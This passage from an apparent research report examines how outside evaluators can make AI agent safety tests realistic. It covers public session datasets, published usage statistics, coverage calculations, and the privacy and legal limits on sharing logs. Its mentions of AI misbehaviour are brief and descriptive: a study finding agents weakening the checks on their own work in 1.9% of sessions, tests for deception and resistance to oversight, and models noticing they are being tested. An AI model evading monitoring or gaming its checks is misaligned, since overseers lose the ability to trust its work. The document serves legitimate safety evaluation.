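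The researchers compared the resulting ranking with published scores from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool. Eleven models had scores from both methods, although the researchers had to infer some of the names on Anthropic's chart from release dates. The rank correlation was 0.97, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

This agreement is strange because the two methods have little in common. Petri uses long synthetic scenarios to test for deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of brief, everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. The first is that a model's everyday replies may indicate how safely it behaves in general, including in high-stakes situations. The second, more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on ordinary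 faults, such as hallucination or complying too readily. In that case, an evaluator could learn little from the agreement about rare, dangerous behaviour.

Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. Both sets of scores show a similar trend over time, and any two measures that improve steadily with newer models will rank those models in much the same order.

The judge is another weak point because it is an OpenAI model and might favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The study also had no production rates from the other three developers, so it can't establish whether the ranking holds in real use.

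### Coding sessions that developers publish

The best public records of agents' activity come from software projects. Many programmers keep their code in public repositories on GitHub, and some store their agents' transcripts there too.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from about 700 repositories, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. The programmers had installed Entire, a tool that records each session and links it to the code they commit. Two benchmarks, SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, already use these sessions to build simulated users.

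The sample consists of early adopters who work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. It contains no proprietary company code. It also leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work, because the log is published only with a commit. This may be the worst omission for a safety estimate, since people are likely to throw away the results of a serious failure. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average success score would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100 if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and deserved a zero.

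SWE-chat also changes as it grows. Between April and September 2026, the number of sessions more than tripled, and the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44% to 59%. The agents may have improved, but the new users may also work differently.

Evaluators can measure rates of misbehaviour from real sessions without simulation. Baumann and colleagues cite a study by Transluce, an AI research lab, that found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. Monitor evasion means that an agent weakens the checks on its own work without permission. The study directly measured the kind of event that safety tests try to forecast, but only for the people and projects in the sample.

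Baumann and colleagues partly checked SWE-chat against private data, using figures Anthropic has published on how people use Claude Code. The lengths of turns were broadly consistent. But Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of SWE-chat turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. A test builder could therefore use SWE-chat with some confidence to estimate typical running times, but not how often the agent asks questions.

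*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier version of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as text files in the project folder. Most of the SpecStory sessions took place in code editors rather than on the command line, which helps balance SWE-chat. But they come only from people who installed SpecStory and left its files in a public repository, and those people could have deleted embarrassing or confidential sessions before making the files public. No known study has checked the SpecStory sample against a developer's private logs.

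### Cloud sessions that GitHub makes public

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) did not need volunteers. GitHub runs coding agents on its own servers and lets anyone view the log of every session in a public repository. The researchers collected 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, from 40,565 repositories, with the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results.

AgentLogs fixes the problem of abandoned work, but GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of its runs. The dataset covers only public repositories that at least ten GitHub users have starred (bookmarked), and it contains nothing from agents on programmers' own machines. The underlying model is unknown for a quarter of the sessions.

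Statistics from the same company's private logs give some idea of how narrow the public data is. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million Copilot sessions in the code editors Visual Studio and VS Code from one week in June 2026. It published statistics but not the logs. The averages below treat each user request as an instruction, because AgentLogs uses "session" for the work on one instruction and the other studies use it for a whole conversation. The SWE-chat averages and the first AgentLogs figure come from dividing the published totals.

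| Source | Instructions per conversation | Tool calls per instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in code editors (private logs) | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| SWE-chat | about 13 | about 9 |
| AgentLogs | about 1.7 | 45.6 |

Agents in SWE-chat do about as much work per instruction as those in the private logs, although the conversations are about twice as long. In AgentLogs, users give far fewer instructions and the agent makes six times as many tool calls for each. This reflects how programmers use cloud agents, handing over work and leaving the agent alone. An evaluator who used AgentLogs to design tests for an editor agent would therefore make the runs much too long and have the user give far too few instructions.

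Liu and colleagues sampled only US regions and left out the cloud agent, so their figures can't validate AgentLogs for the product it covers. Two datasets with similar averages can also differ at the extremes, where safety problems often occur.

Public sources also differ on how much humans supervise agents. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examines 7,581 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and finds that 58% involved no human intervention. In SWE-chat, Claude Code users interrupted or pushed back on the agent in about half of their turns. The two studies count different things, but a test builder would simulate a user who rarely speaks if they relied on the first and one who objects about every other turn if they relied on the second.

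Despite these gaps, AgentLogs may let outsiders attempt a simulation that previously required a developer's logs. It contains trajectories and 28 million tool calls, and the code is in public repositories, so it could supply rough versions of three of the four aids that OpenAI gave its tool simulator. Each session also starts in a fresh sandbox, so it should depend on fewer unrecorded files than a session on a programmer's laptop would. Matching a session to the exact version of the code could still be difficult, because the dataset doesn't include commits. No one appears to have tried a full simulation with AgentLogs or compared the resulting rates with those from private data.

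### Code changes without the session

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers more projects in less detail, with 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents from 116,211 public repositories. A pull request contains the finished change, not the steps that led to it. If an agent deleted a test database while making a good repair, the pull request might look normal.

AIDev identifies agents' work through bot accounts, labels and commit metadata, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains. It therefore misses agent-written code that programmers commit under their own names without these marks, and sessions that never reach a pull request. In AIDev's most detailed subset, Codex wrote 21,799 of 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code wrote 459, or about 1.4%. In SWE-chat, Claude Code accounts for about 69% of sessions, partly because Entire supported it first. Neither share reliably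 estimates how much people use Claude Code, and there is no known comparison of AIDev with private usage logs.

### Tool registries and routing statistics

Some public sources contain no sessions but can still suggest which tools and tasks a test should include. Many agents use add-on tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a model to software such as a calendar, a database or a browser. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, catalogued 177,436 such tools on GitHub and the public registry Smithery.

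Stein used downloads as a rough measure of use. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something outside the model, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. A test suite in which the agent can only look things up would therefore have become much less representative. Evaluators can also use registries to spot new kinds of tools early. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own calendar tool and eight months before OpenAI did.

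A download records an installation, though, and the agent may never call the tool. The counts also leave out tools that run remotely, private copies and the ready-made connectors in chat products. Stein cautions that the counts may mostly reflect what programmers are trying out. Stein checked them against Smithery's counts of actual use and found that IT tools made up 80% of use, compared with 90% of downloads. The similar shares support the general picture, but Smithery's users are also a selected group, and the check didn't include any agent developer's logs.

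Registries also omit the tools built into an agent, which are the ones used most in coding. In SWE-chat, MCP tools account for only 1.4% of tool calls, and shell commands, file reads and edits are far more common. An evaluator could use Stein's figures to choose add-on tools for a test environment, but not to set the overall mix of actions.

Model-routing statistics have a different bias. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers, publishes how its traffic divides among types of task. These figures leave out customers who buy directly from a developer, and they count tokens, so one long agent run can outweigh hundreds of short questions.

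Stein compares OpenRouter's shares with figures that Anthropic published from its private records of API use. Computing and mathematics made up 58% of OpenRouter's tokens and 52% of Anthropic's usage, which is fairly close given the different units and customers. Office and administrative work made up 3% on OpenRouter and 15% at Anthropic. An evaluator who weighted a test suite by OpenRouter's traffic would give coding about the right weight for Anthropic's customers, but would give office tasks only a fifth of the weight they should have.

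## Which usage statistics would an outside evaluator need, and which are published?

An evaluator who took weights from OpenRouter can correct them using only Anthropic's figure of 15% for office work, without reading anyone's conversations. This figure is an aggregate statistic, meaning a count, share or percentile computed over many users and released without individual records. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity have all published such statistics about their agents, mostly to describe how people work with them. Test builders can use some of these figures directly, but several statistics that matter for safety are unpublished.

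### Nine statistics and the settings they fix

Anyone who builds a test suite for agents has to choose a value for each setting below, even if they don't know what happens in real use.

| Statistic | Test setting it fixes |
|---|---|
| Task type | Which tasks the suite contains and how much weight each one gets |
| Session length | Number of user requests, time limit and step limit |
| Length of prior history | How much earlier work the agent starts with, and whether the harness has already compacted it |
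| Tools connected | Which tools the sandbox offers, and in what combinations |
| Tool failure rate | How often a tool returns an error or hangs |
| Permission mode | Whether the agent waits for approval before it acts |
| Human interruptions | How often the simulated user steps in, and why |
| Credentials in reach | Which passwords, keys and live systems the agent could use |
| Reversibility of actions | How many actions have permanent effects, and whether backups exist |

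How much damage an agent's mistake can do depends largely on its credentials and on whether the action can be reversed. A careless delete command wastes a few minutes in a scratch folder but could be disastrous if the agent has credentials for a customer database.

Tool failures affect results a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmarks in which tool-use errors account for more than half of failed tasks, and OpenAI's researchers noted that unexpected failures often lead models to misbehave. A sandbox therefore omits a common trigger for misbehavior if its tools always work, and overstates how often models misbehave if too many of its tools are broken.

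### How long agents run and who supervises them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the fullest set of published figures. It draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic can't reliably link API calls into sessions, so the API figures describe single actions.

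The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Baumann and colleagues found a similar spread in SWE-chat, with a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes.

Customers' copies of the telemetry can also supply such figures. *AI Agent Autonomy*, published in a software vendor's newsletter, jellyfishresearch, used such copies to measure the length of whole Claude Code sessions rather than turns. The median was one minute, the 95th percentile 8 minutes, the 99th 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. The dataset is proprietary, so outsiders can't check it. If the figures are right, a test suite with a ten-minute limit would cut off between 1% and 5% of sessions, including the long unattended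 runs that a safety test should cover.

An evaluator can't infer one product's run lengths from another's, even for the same task. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares sessions in which people gave nearly identical first requests to two Perplexity products. The search product worked on its own for 33 seconds per session, and the agent, Computer, for 26 minutes.

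Anthropic also measured how closely people supervise Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

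An evaluator can't use these figures to calculate how common automatic approval is overall without knowing how many sessions come from users at each level of experience. SWE-chat does report an overall interruption rate of 4.5% of turns. That is close to Anthropic's figure for beginners, which is odd because SWE-chat's users are early adopters.

Knowing why users interrupt agents helps evaluators write realistic simulated users. According to Anthropic, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements partway through. A simulated user who objects only to dangerous actions would behave quite differently from these users.

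### What people ask agents to do

The best figures on coding task types come from a second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model classified each session as one of nine kinds of work. Writing new code made up 25% of sessions, fixing broken code 26%, and testing code or orchestrating other agents 5%. Operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, made up 17%, planning and exploring 14%, and data analysis and prose together 13%.

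A typical session had about four user requests, each followed by about ten actions, so the agent has taken roughly 30 actions by the time the fourth request arrives. This is a crude guide to how much history a test should include, because it doesn't account for how long the files were or how often the harness compacted the conversation. Copilot conversations in code editors were a little longer, at 6.1 requests in the Microsoft data that Liu and colleagues analysed.

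OpenAI's main contribution is a comparison of Codex use among individuals, outside organisations and its own staff, published in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). In one week of June 2026, about 67% of organisational users never ran two agents at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI staff. About 30% of organisational users and 96% of staff used at least one skill, a reusable set of instructions for a task.

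These differences weaken OpenAI's forecasts for coding agents, which it based on sessions from its own staff. Even a perfect imitation of those sessions would not match the mix of customers' sessions. Johnston and colleagues say that use inside OpenAI is not representative of a typical organisation, though they think it may show where others are heading.

They also found that the first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. A test suite made up only of opening requests would therefore have larger tasks, on average, than real use does, and would miss the small follow-up requests that come after the agent has done a lot of work.

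*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers use of the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. Productivity tasks made up 36% of requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The categories include buying goods, sending email and trading shares, all of which can be hard to undo.

The Comet study also gives a rough idea of how many websites a test has to imitate. The five most common sites made up 97% of music requests, so a handful of fake sites would be enough for that category. The top five made up only 28% of account management requests, which include logging in and changing settings. An evaluator who built five sites for each category would cover the harmless requests far better than the ones that involve someone's accounts.

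### Safeguards and irreversible actions

Anthropic found that 80% of the API calls it sampled came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the calls, and 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

A model produced these labels from the context of each call, and the labels sometimes indicated human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. The labels could also miss human involvement, because a customer's staff might review the agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

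Surveys can cover some of what developers' logs leave out, since the people who run an agent know who checks its output. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 interviews with teams that had deployed agents. Stein summarises it as showing that current deployments focus on tasks with few steps. But survey results depend on practitioners' memory and on who agrees to take part, and practitioners are unlikely to know how often a tool fails.

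The 0.8% figure is also hard to use when designing tests, because it is a share of actions, while safety rates are usually calculated per session. Suppose every session has 40 actions. If the irreversible actions fill a few sessions completely, only 0.8% of sessions contain any. If no session contains more than one, 32% of sessions do. An evaluator needs to know how these actions are distributed across sessions to decide how many tests should include them.

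Anthropic can't tell real use from testing in its API data. It scored groups of similar actions for risk, and one of the riskiest groups involved hiding code that steals API keys. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest groups are security evaluations, so an outside evaluator who copied them to make a test suite more realistic could be imitating other people's tests.

The table shows the closest published figure for each statistic. It leaves out the Perplexity and Copilot figures given above.

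| Statistic | Closest published figure | Product, period and source | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | Shares for nine kinds of work | Claude Code, October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic | Non-interactive sessions |
| Session length | Median turn 45 seconds; 99.9th percentile over 45 minutes | Claude Code, to January 2026, Anthropic | Length by permission mode and credentials |
| Prior history | About four requests per session | Claude Code, October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic | Amount of text carried over; frequency of compaction |
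| Tools connected | 60% of turns use a tool | Codex, one week in June 2026, Johnston and colleagues | Which tools are available together |
| Tool failure rate | None in the Anthropic or OpenAI reports | – | Rate for each tool and type of error |
| Permission mode | Full automatic approval in 20% to over 40% of sessions, depending on experience | Claude Code, users who joined after 19 September 2025, Anthropic | Overall share |
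| Human interruptions | 5% to 9% of turns, depending on experience | Claude Code, same users, Anthropic | Rate for risky and harmless actions |
| Credentials in reach | No share; 12% of the agent's own stops were to request missing access | Claude Code, late 2025 to early 2026, Anthropic | Share of sessions with live credentials |
| Reversibility | 0.8% of actions irreversible | Anthropic's API, late 2025 to early 2026, Anthropic | Share of sessions; real use separated from tests |

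The missing failure rate should be fairly easy to supply, because Claude Code already logs failed tool calls. Until a developer publishes it, outsiders can estimate the rate from SWE-chat or AgentLogs. Credentials are harder to report, because a key may sit in a file that the agent never opens, and the log wouldn't show it.

Most of these figures will also need frequent updates. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of Codex users who invoked a skill in a given week rose from 5.4% to 26.6% between March and June 2026. An evaluation suite based on the March figure would have greatly underrepresented skill use by June.

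### Why separate totals are not enough

Even a complete set of totals wouldn't be enough to work out how often sessions go wrong, because the danger often lies in a combination of conditions. In an invented example, automatic approval is on in 20% of sessions, and live credentials are in reach in 10%. Sessions with both go wrong 5% of the time, and all others 0.1% of the time. The overall rate depends on how many sessions have both, which the totals don't show. The table gives the calculation for 100,000 sessions.

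| Overlap | Sessions with both | Unsafe sessions | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0.1% |
| What chance would produce | 2,000 | 198 | 0.198% |
| Full | 10,000 | 590 | 0.59% |

All three rows fit the same published totals, yet the highest rate is nearly six times the lowest. An evaluator would need a cross-tabulation, which counts sessions for each combination of conditions, to tell which row is right.

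There are good reasons to expect the two conditions to be related, unlike in the middle row. A bank might forbid automatic approval wherever live credentials are present, which would push the overlap towards zero. Or the senior engineers who hold the credentials might also be the ones who turn on automatic approval because they are tired of approving every step, which would push the overlap towards the maximum.

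In Anthropic's API sample, 13% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had no human involvement, compared with 33% on the most complex. An evaluator who combined separate totals for complexity and supervision as if they were independent would underestimate how often agents do complex work without human involvement.

Developers have published a few other breakdowns of this kind, but they are hard to combine. Anthropic's February study breaks down automatic approval by how many Claude Code sessions a person has had. Its June study breaks down the amount of work per request by the user's expertise in the task, and finds that each request leads to about five actions for beginners and about twelve for experts. A person with 750 Claude Code sessions may still be a beginner at the task, so the two results should not be merged into one picture of an "expert" who approves everything and delegates a lot.

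A developer also can't just publish every combination. Nine statistics with three levels each would produce a table of 19,683 cells, most of them nearly empty. Small cells could expose individual customers, and Anthropic already drops groups of actions that involve too few customers. Developers could also protect customers by adding random noise. With either method, the rare and dangerous combinations are the most likely to disappear from the table.

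It would be more practical to request only the few combinations that matter most. A table of permission mode (automatic or not), live credentials (present or not) and irreversible actions (any or none), split by Anthropic's nine kinds of work, would have 72 cells. The developer could also state what share of sessions fell into the cells it had to drop, so that an evaluator would know how much of real use was missing, though not what it looked like.

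### Checking a suite against the figures

To use any of these tables, an evaluator first has to sort the tests into the developer's categories. Without clear definitions, two people may label the same task differently, for example as "operating software" or "fixing broken code". Johnston and colleagues publish the instructions that their classifier used for Codex tasks, so an outsider can apply them to a test suite.

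The next step is to look for kinds of session that the suite doesn't cover. For example, a suite made up entirely of bug repairs would have covered 33% of the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied in October 2025, but 19% by April 2026, even if its tests hadn't changed. Over the same period, operating software rose from 14% to 21% of sessions. The suite would have missed this work, which includes deploying and configuring software, where a mistake is more likely to reach a live system.

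Adding tests for writing, testing and orchestrating code would raise the coverage to 56% of sessions over the whole period. The evaluator could then reweight the results for those sessions by multiplying each kind's share of all sessions by its unsafe rate and adding the products. If the agent acts unsafely in 0.1% of those sessions, they contribute 0.056 percentage points to the overall unsafe rate. The other 44% could in principle all be safe or all be unsafe, so the evaluator can only say that the overall rate is between 0.056% and about 44%.

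This range is too wide to be useful for a decision, but a modest number of tests can narrow it. If the evaluator runs 300 new tests drawn from the missing kinds of work in their real proportions, and none goes wrong, the rate for those kinds is probably below 1%. (If the true rate were 1%, all 300 tests would go well only about 5% of the time.) The range then shrinks to between 0.056% and 0.5%, which is still wide but much less misleading than reporting 0.1% for the whole product. It also assumes that the tests are realistic, which no table of shares can guarantee.

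An evaluator can handle missing totals in the same way. In the example of automatic approval and live credentials, suppose the suite has measured an unsafe rate of 5% for sessions with both and 0.1% for the rest. Nobody has published how often credentials are in reach, so the evaluator knows only that 20% of sessions have automatic approval. The share with both could be anything from zero to 20%, which puts the overall unsafe rate between 0.1% and 1.08%. If the developer publishes that credentials are in reach in 10% of sessions, the upper limit falls to 0.59%. If it also publishes that 4% of sessions have both, the evaluator can estimate the overall rate at about 0.3%.

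## Why can developers not simply hand over the logs?

Session logs can reveal a great deal about an individual customer, unlike a count of sessions with live credentials. Developers therefore have the strongest reasons to withhold the logs, which evaluators need to make tests realistic.

### What an agent log contains

In the earlier example, a programmer asks an agent to repair a failing test in a company's billing code. In a chat, the programmer would paste in the test and the error message, and the log would hold only what they pasted. An agent finds its own material, so its log can also hold things the programmer never chose to share. The agent reads the surrounding source code, which belongs to the employer, and opens a configuration file that contains the database password. It checks the project's history, which lists colleagues' names and email addresses, and looks up the customer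 record that triggers the bug. If the programmer has connected a mailbox, the agent may also read the emails in which that customer complained about an invoice.

All of this ends up in the log, which therefore covers people who have never used the product. The programmer may not have looked at much of it. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists things people entrust to the company, including files, credentials, payment information and agents that act for users.

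Passwords and keys need different treatment from names. Anyone who reads a live key in a log can use it until somebody changes it. Scanning software can find keys that follow a standard format, but it may miss a password that someone made up, because the password can look like any other word.

### Why deleting names is not enough

In 2006 the internet company AOL released roughly 20 million search queries from about 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Within days, reporters at The New York Times had traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for people with her surname and for services in her town.

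Language models have made it much easier to identify people from anonymised text. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked GPT-4 to infer personal attributes, such as location, age and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and the researchers concluded that existing tools for anonymising text gave little protection. A handful of such details is often enough to identify someone, even though an age and a town alone are not.

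Coding sessions can be even easier to trace. If the code is public, a search for an unusual function name leads to the repository, where the commit history shows who wrote the code. Even if the code is private, an internal server address or the name of an unreleased product may identify the company.

The software that removes these details is also more likely to miss one in a long session. Suppose it misses an identifying detail in 1 of every 1,000 tool responses. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions, so if misses are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%. In a sample of 100,000 sessions, about 3,900 would still contain identifying details. Real misses probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower that number, but a developer would struggle to get it to zero.

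### The European tests for anonymity

The number matters legally because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, proposed three tests of anonymity in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The table applies those tests to the billing session after software has deleted the names.

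| Test | What it requires | The billing session |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No unique combination of details relates to a single person | Fails: hardly any two long sessions are alike |
| No linkage | Nobody can match the record to other data about the same person | Fails if the commit or the complaint also exists elsewhere |
| No inference | Nobody can use the data to learn something specific and consequential about an individual | Probably fails: the session may show who made a costly mistake |

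Data that passes all three tests is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but the developer has to examine whether the failure would let someone single out a person. The chance of identification can be above zero, but it must be insignificant in practice for everyone in the dataset. A few thousand traceable sessions would therefore make the whole sample personal data unless the developer could separate them out.

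As a rule of thumb, the EDPB regards detailed individual records as the easiest to re-identify and statistical summaries as safer. But even summaries can reveal information about individuals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and another report shows that the five in one team earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A developer that publishes overlapping tables of agent use would have to watch for the same problem.

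Whether scrubbed logs count as personal data also depends on who receives them. If an evaluator works on the developer's behalf, the EDPB judges the data from the developer's position, and the developer can usually identify its users. If the evaluator is independent and sets its own purposes for using the data, the EDPB considers whether the evaluator could identify them. The same logs could therefore be personal data at OpenAI and anonymous at an independent institute. But the institute must also consider anyone likely to obtain the logs from it, including hackers if its security is weak.

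The EDPB advises against relying on evaluators' lack of interest in who the users are, because motives change and people can identify someone by accident. A contractual promise not to identify anyone helps only as a supplement to technical protection, since the parties can revise or ignore the contract.

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, assumes a motive. Its "motivated intruder" test is whether a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge could identify someone using the internet, public records and ordinary enquiries. This intruder has no hacking skills and doesn't commit burglary, whereas the EDPB's list of people to consider includes cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies. Data may therefore pass the British test more easily, but a reasonably competent person can now ask an agent to do the searching, and the EDPB expects agents to make re-identification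 quicker and cheaper.

The European guidelines are still a draft, so the final tests could differ. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain*.

### Sharing data that is still personal

Developers can lawfully share personal data if they have a legal basis, such as consent, and tell users who will receive it. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that the duty to tell people about recipients applies when a company collects the data, even if the recipient won't be able to identify anyone, so a developer can't make up for a missing notice by removing identifying details from the logs later. It would be easier to start a sharing programme with future sessions than with old ones.

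Users' existing consent is usually too narrow to cover sharing logs with outside evaluators. Anthropic's consumer setting asks whether the company may use sessions to improve its models, and a user who agrees may not expect an outside organisation to read them. The colleagues and customers who appear in the billing session haven't agreed to anything.

The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research, which might help some evaluators. The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on such research in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* describes them as an attempt to give researchers more clarity. A university group that studies how agents fail would probably have a better claim to this leniency than a firm that a developer pays to test a product.

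### Contracts, trade secrets and security

Developers typically handle business customers' data on those customers' instructions, so they would need each customer's permission to share its sessions. A law firm or hospital might be unable to give permission without breaking promises to its own clients or patients. If a customer has arranged for zero retention, there is normally no log to share.

Trade secrets are a separate obstacle. The customer owns the code, while the developer wants to protect its instructions to the model, its tool designs and the raw chain of thought, which a competitor could use to train a rival model. Secrets lose legal protection if their owner doesn't take reasonable steps to guard them. A developer can share its own secrets under a confidentiality agreement, but it can't waive a customer's privacy. OpenAI already lets METR and Apollo see its models' reasoning in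 test runs.

Evaluators may also be unable to keep the logs secure. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) examine how outsiders could test a model's inner workings remotely. They warn of theft and tampering, including by states, and recommend secure computing environments backed by legal agreements. They prefer evaluations on the developer's premises but consider them unfeasible for now. They are concerned with access to models, but usage logs would attract some of the same attackers. A small nonprofit that held 100,000 agent sessions would have to protect thousands of companies' passwords and source code, probably with a much smaller security team than the developer's.

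These security concerns are a good reason not to send out copies of the logs, but a weaker reason to refuse all access. A developer could keep the logs on its own machines and control what evaluators do there. A court has already made OpenAI grant outsiders controlled access to its logs.

### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to build ChatGPT. The case later became part of a larger group of copyright lawsuits, and the plaintiffs asked for users' conversations as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). OpenAI says in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025)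 that this duty ended on 26 September, although the parties still disagreed about data from the months in between.

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), a law firm's account, puts the news organisations' initial request at 120 million and says they accepted OpenAI's counteroffer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search that sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this in November.

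Her reason also applies to safety testing. OpenAI argues that its copying was fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT competes with the original works. To judge that, the plaintiffs needed to see what ChatGPT produces across ordinary requests, including ones unrelated to newspapers. A keyword search would have hidden how common each kind of use was. An evaluator who received only the conversations that a developer considered relevant to safety would also be unable to tell how common each kind of use was.

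OpenAI objected that no court had ever ordered the release of personal information on this scale, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). It also argued that whole conversations expose more than single questions and answers. That argument would be stronger for agent sessions, which are longer and contain material the user never typed.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to Jones Walker, he accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found them adequately protected by the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting use of the material. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike the subjects of a wiretap. Stein was reviewing Wang's orders for error, so his ruling doesn't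 fully endorse the balance she struck. He found the orders "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

OpenAI then complied with the ruling. It had said beforehand that only the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would see the conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the lawyers and consultants from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case. It also says that Anthropic had been willing to hand over five million user conversations in a separate lawsuit.

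In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), required the parties to agree on a way to remove identifying details. The logs predate a filter that OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The filter changed how the product behaved, so the plaintiffs needed the earlier records as well.

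The parties still dispute the quality of the first sample. In July, The New York Times accused OpenAI of replacing millions of the selected logs with others and redacting the sample until it was "unusable" (*NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026). MediaPost's *Publishers ask judge to sanction OpenAI* reports that the plaintiffs had complained earlier that the redactions covered the addresses of their own websites and articles. OpenAI opposed the motion in August and denied breaching a preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

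These are allegations by one side, but evaluators could run into the same difficulties. If millions of logs went missing for reasons related to their content, the logs that replaced them would distort the usage distribution. Heavy redaction could also remove details that a test needs. An agent can't misuse a password that software has replaced with asterisks, and the model might infer from the asterisks that it is being tested. OpenAI's own forecasts were fairly accurate even though they came from scrubbed chats, so moderate scrubbing may do little harm to chat-based forecasts. No comparable result exists for scrubbed agent sessions.

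On 2 November 2026, the parties in the copyright case were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide the fair use question without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. None of the 2026 orders listed on OpenAI's page concerns the sanctions.

The dispute shows that a developer can give outsiders a large random sample under controls, but OpenAI did so only because a court ordered it to, and evaluators have no similar right to demand evidence. The order also left out business and API customers, and the 20 million conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, before most of today's agents existed. Evaluators could, however, manage with far fewer conversations. OpenAI's test of WildChat used about 100,000.

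### Where the privacy argument is weaker

Developers have strong reasons to refuse to release copies of customers' agent sessions. Scrubbing does not reliably remove sensitive information, the people affected often haven't agreed to the release, and a leak could expose working passwords.

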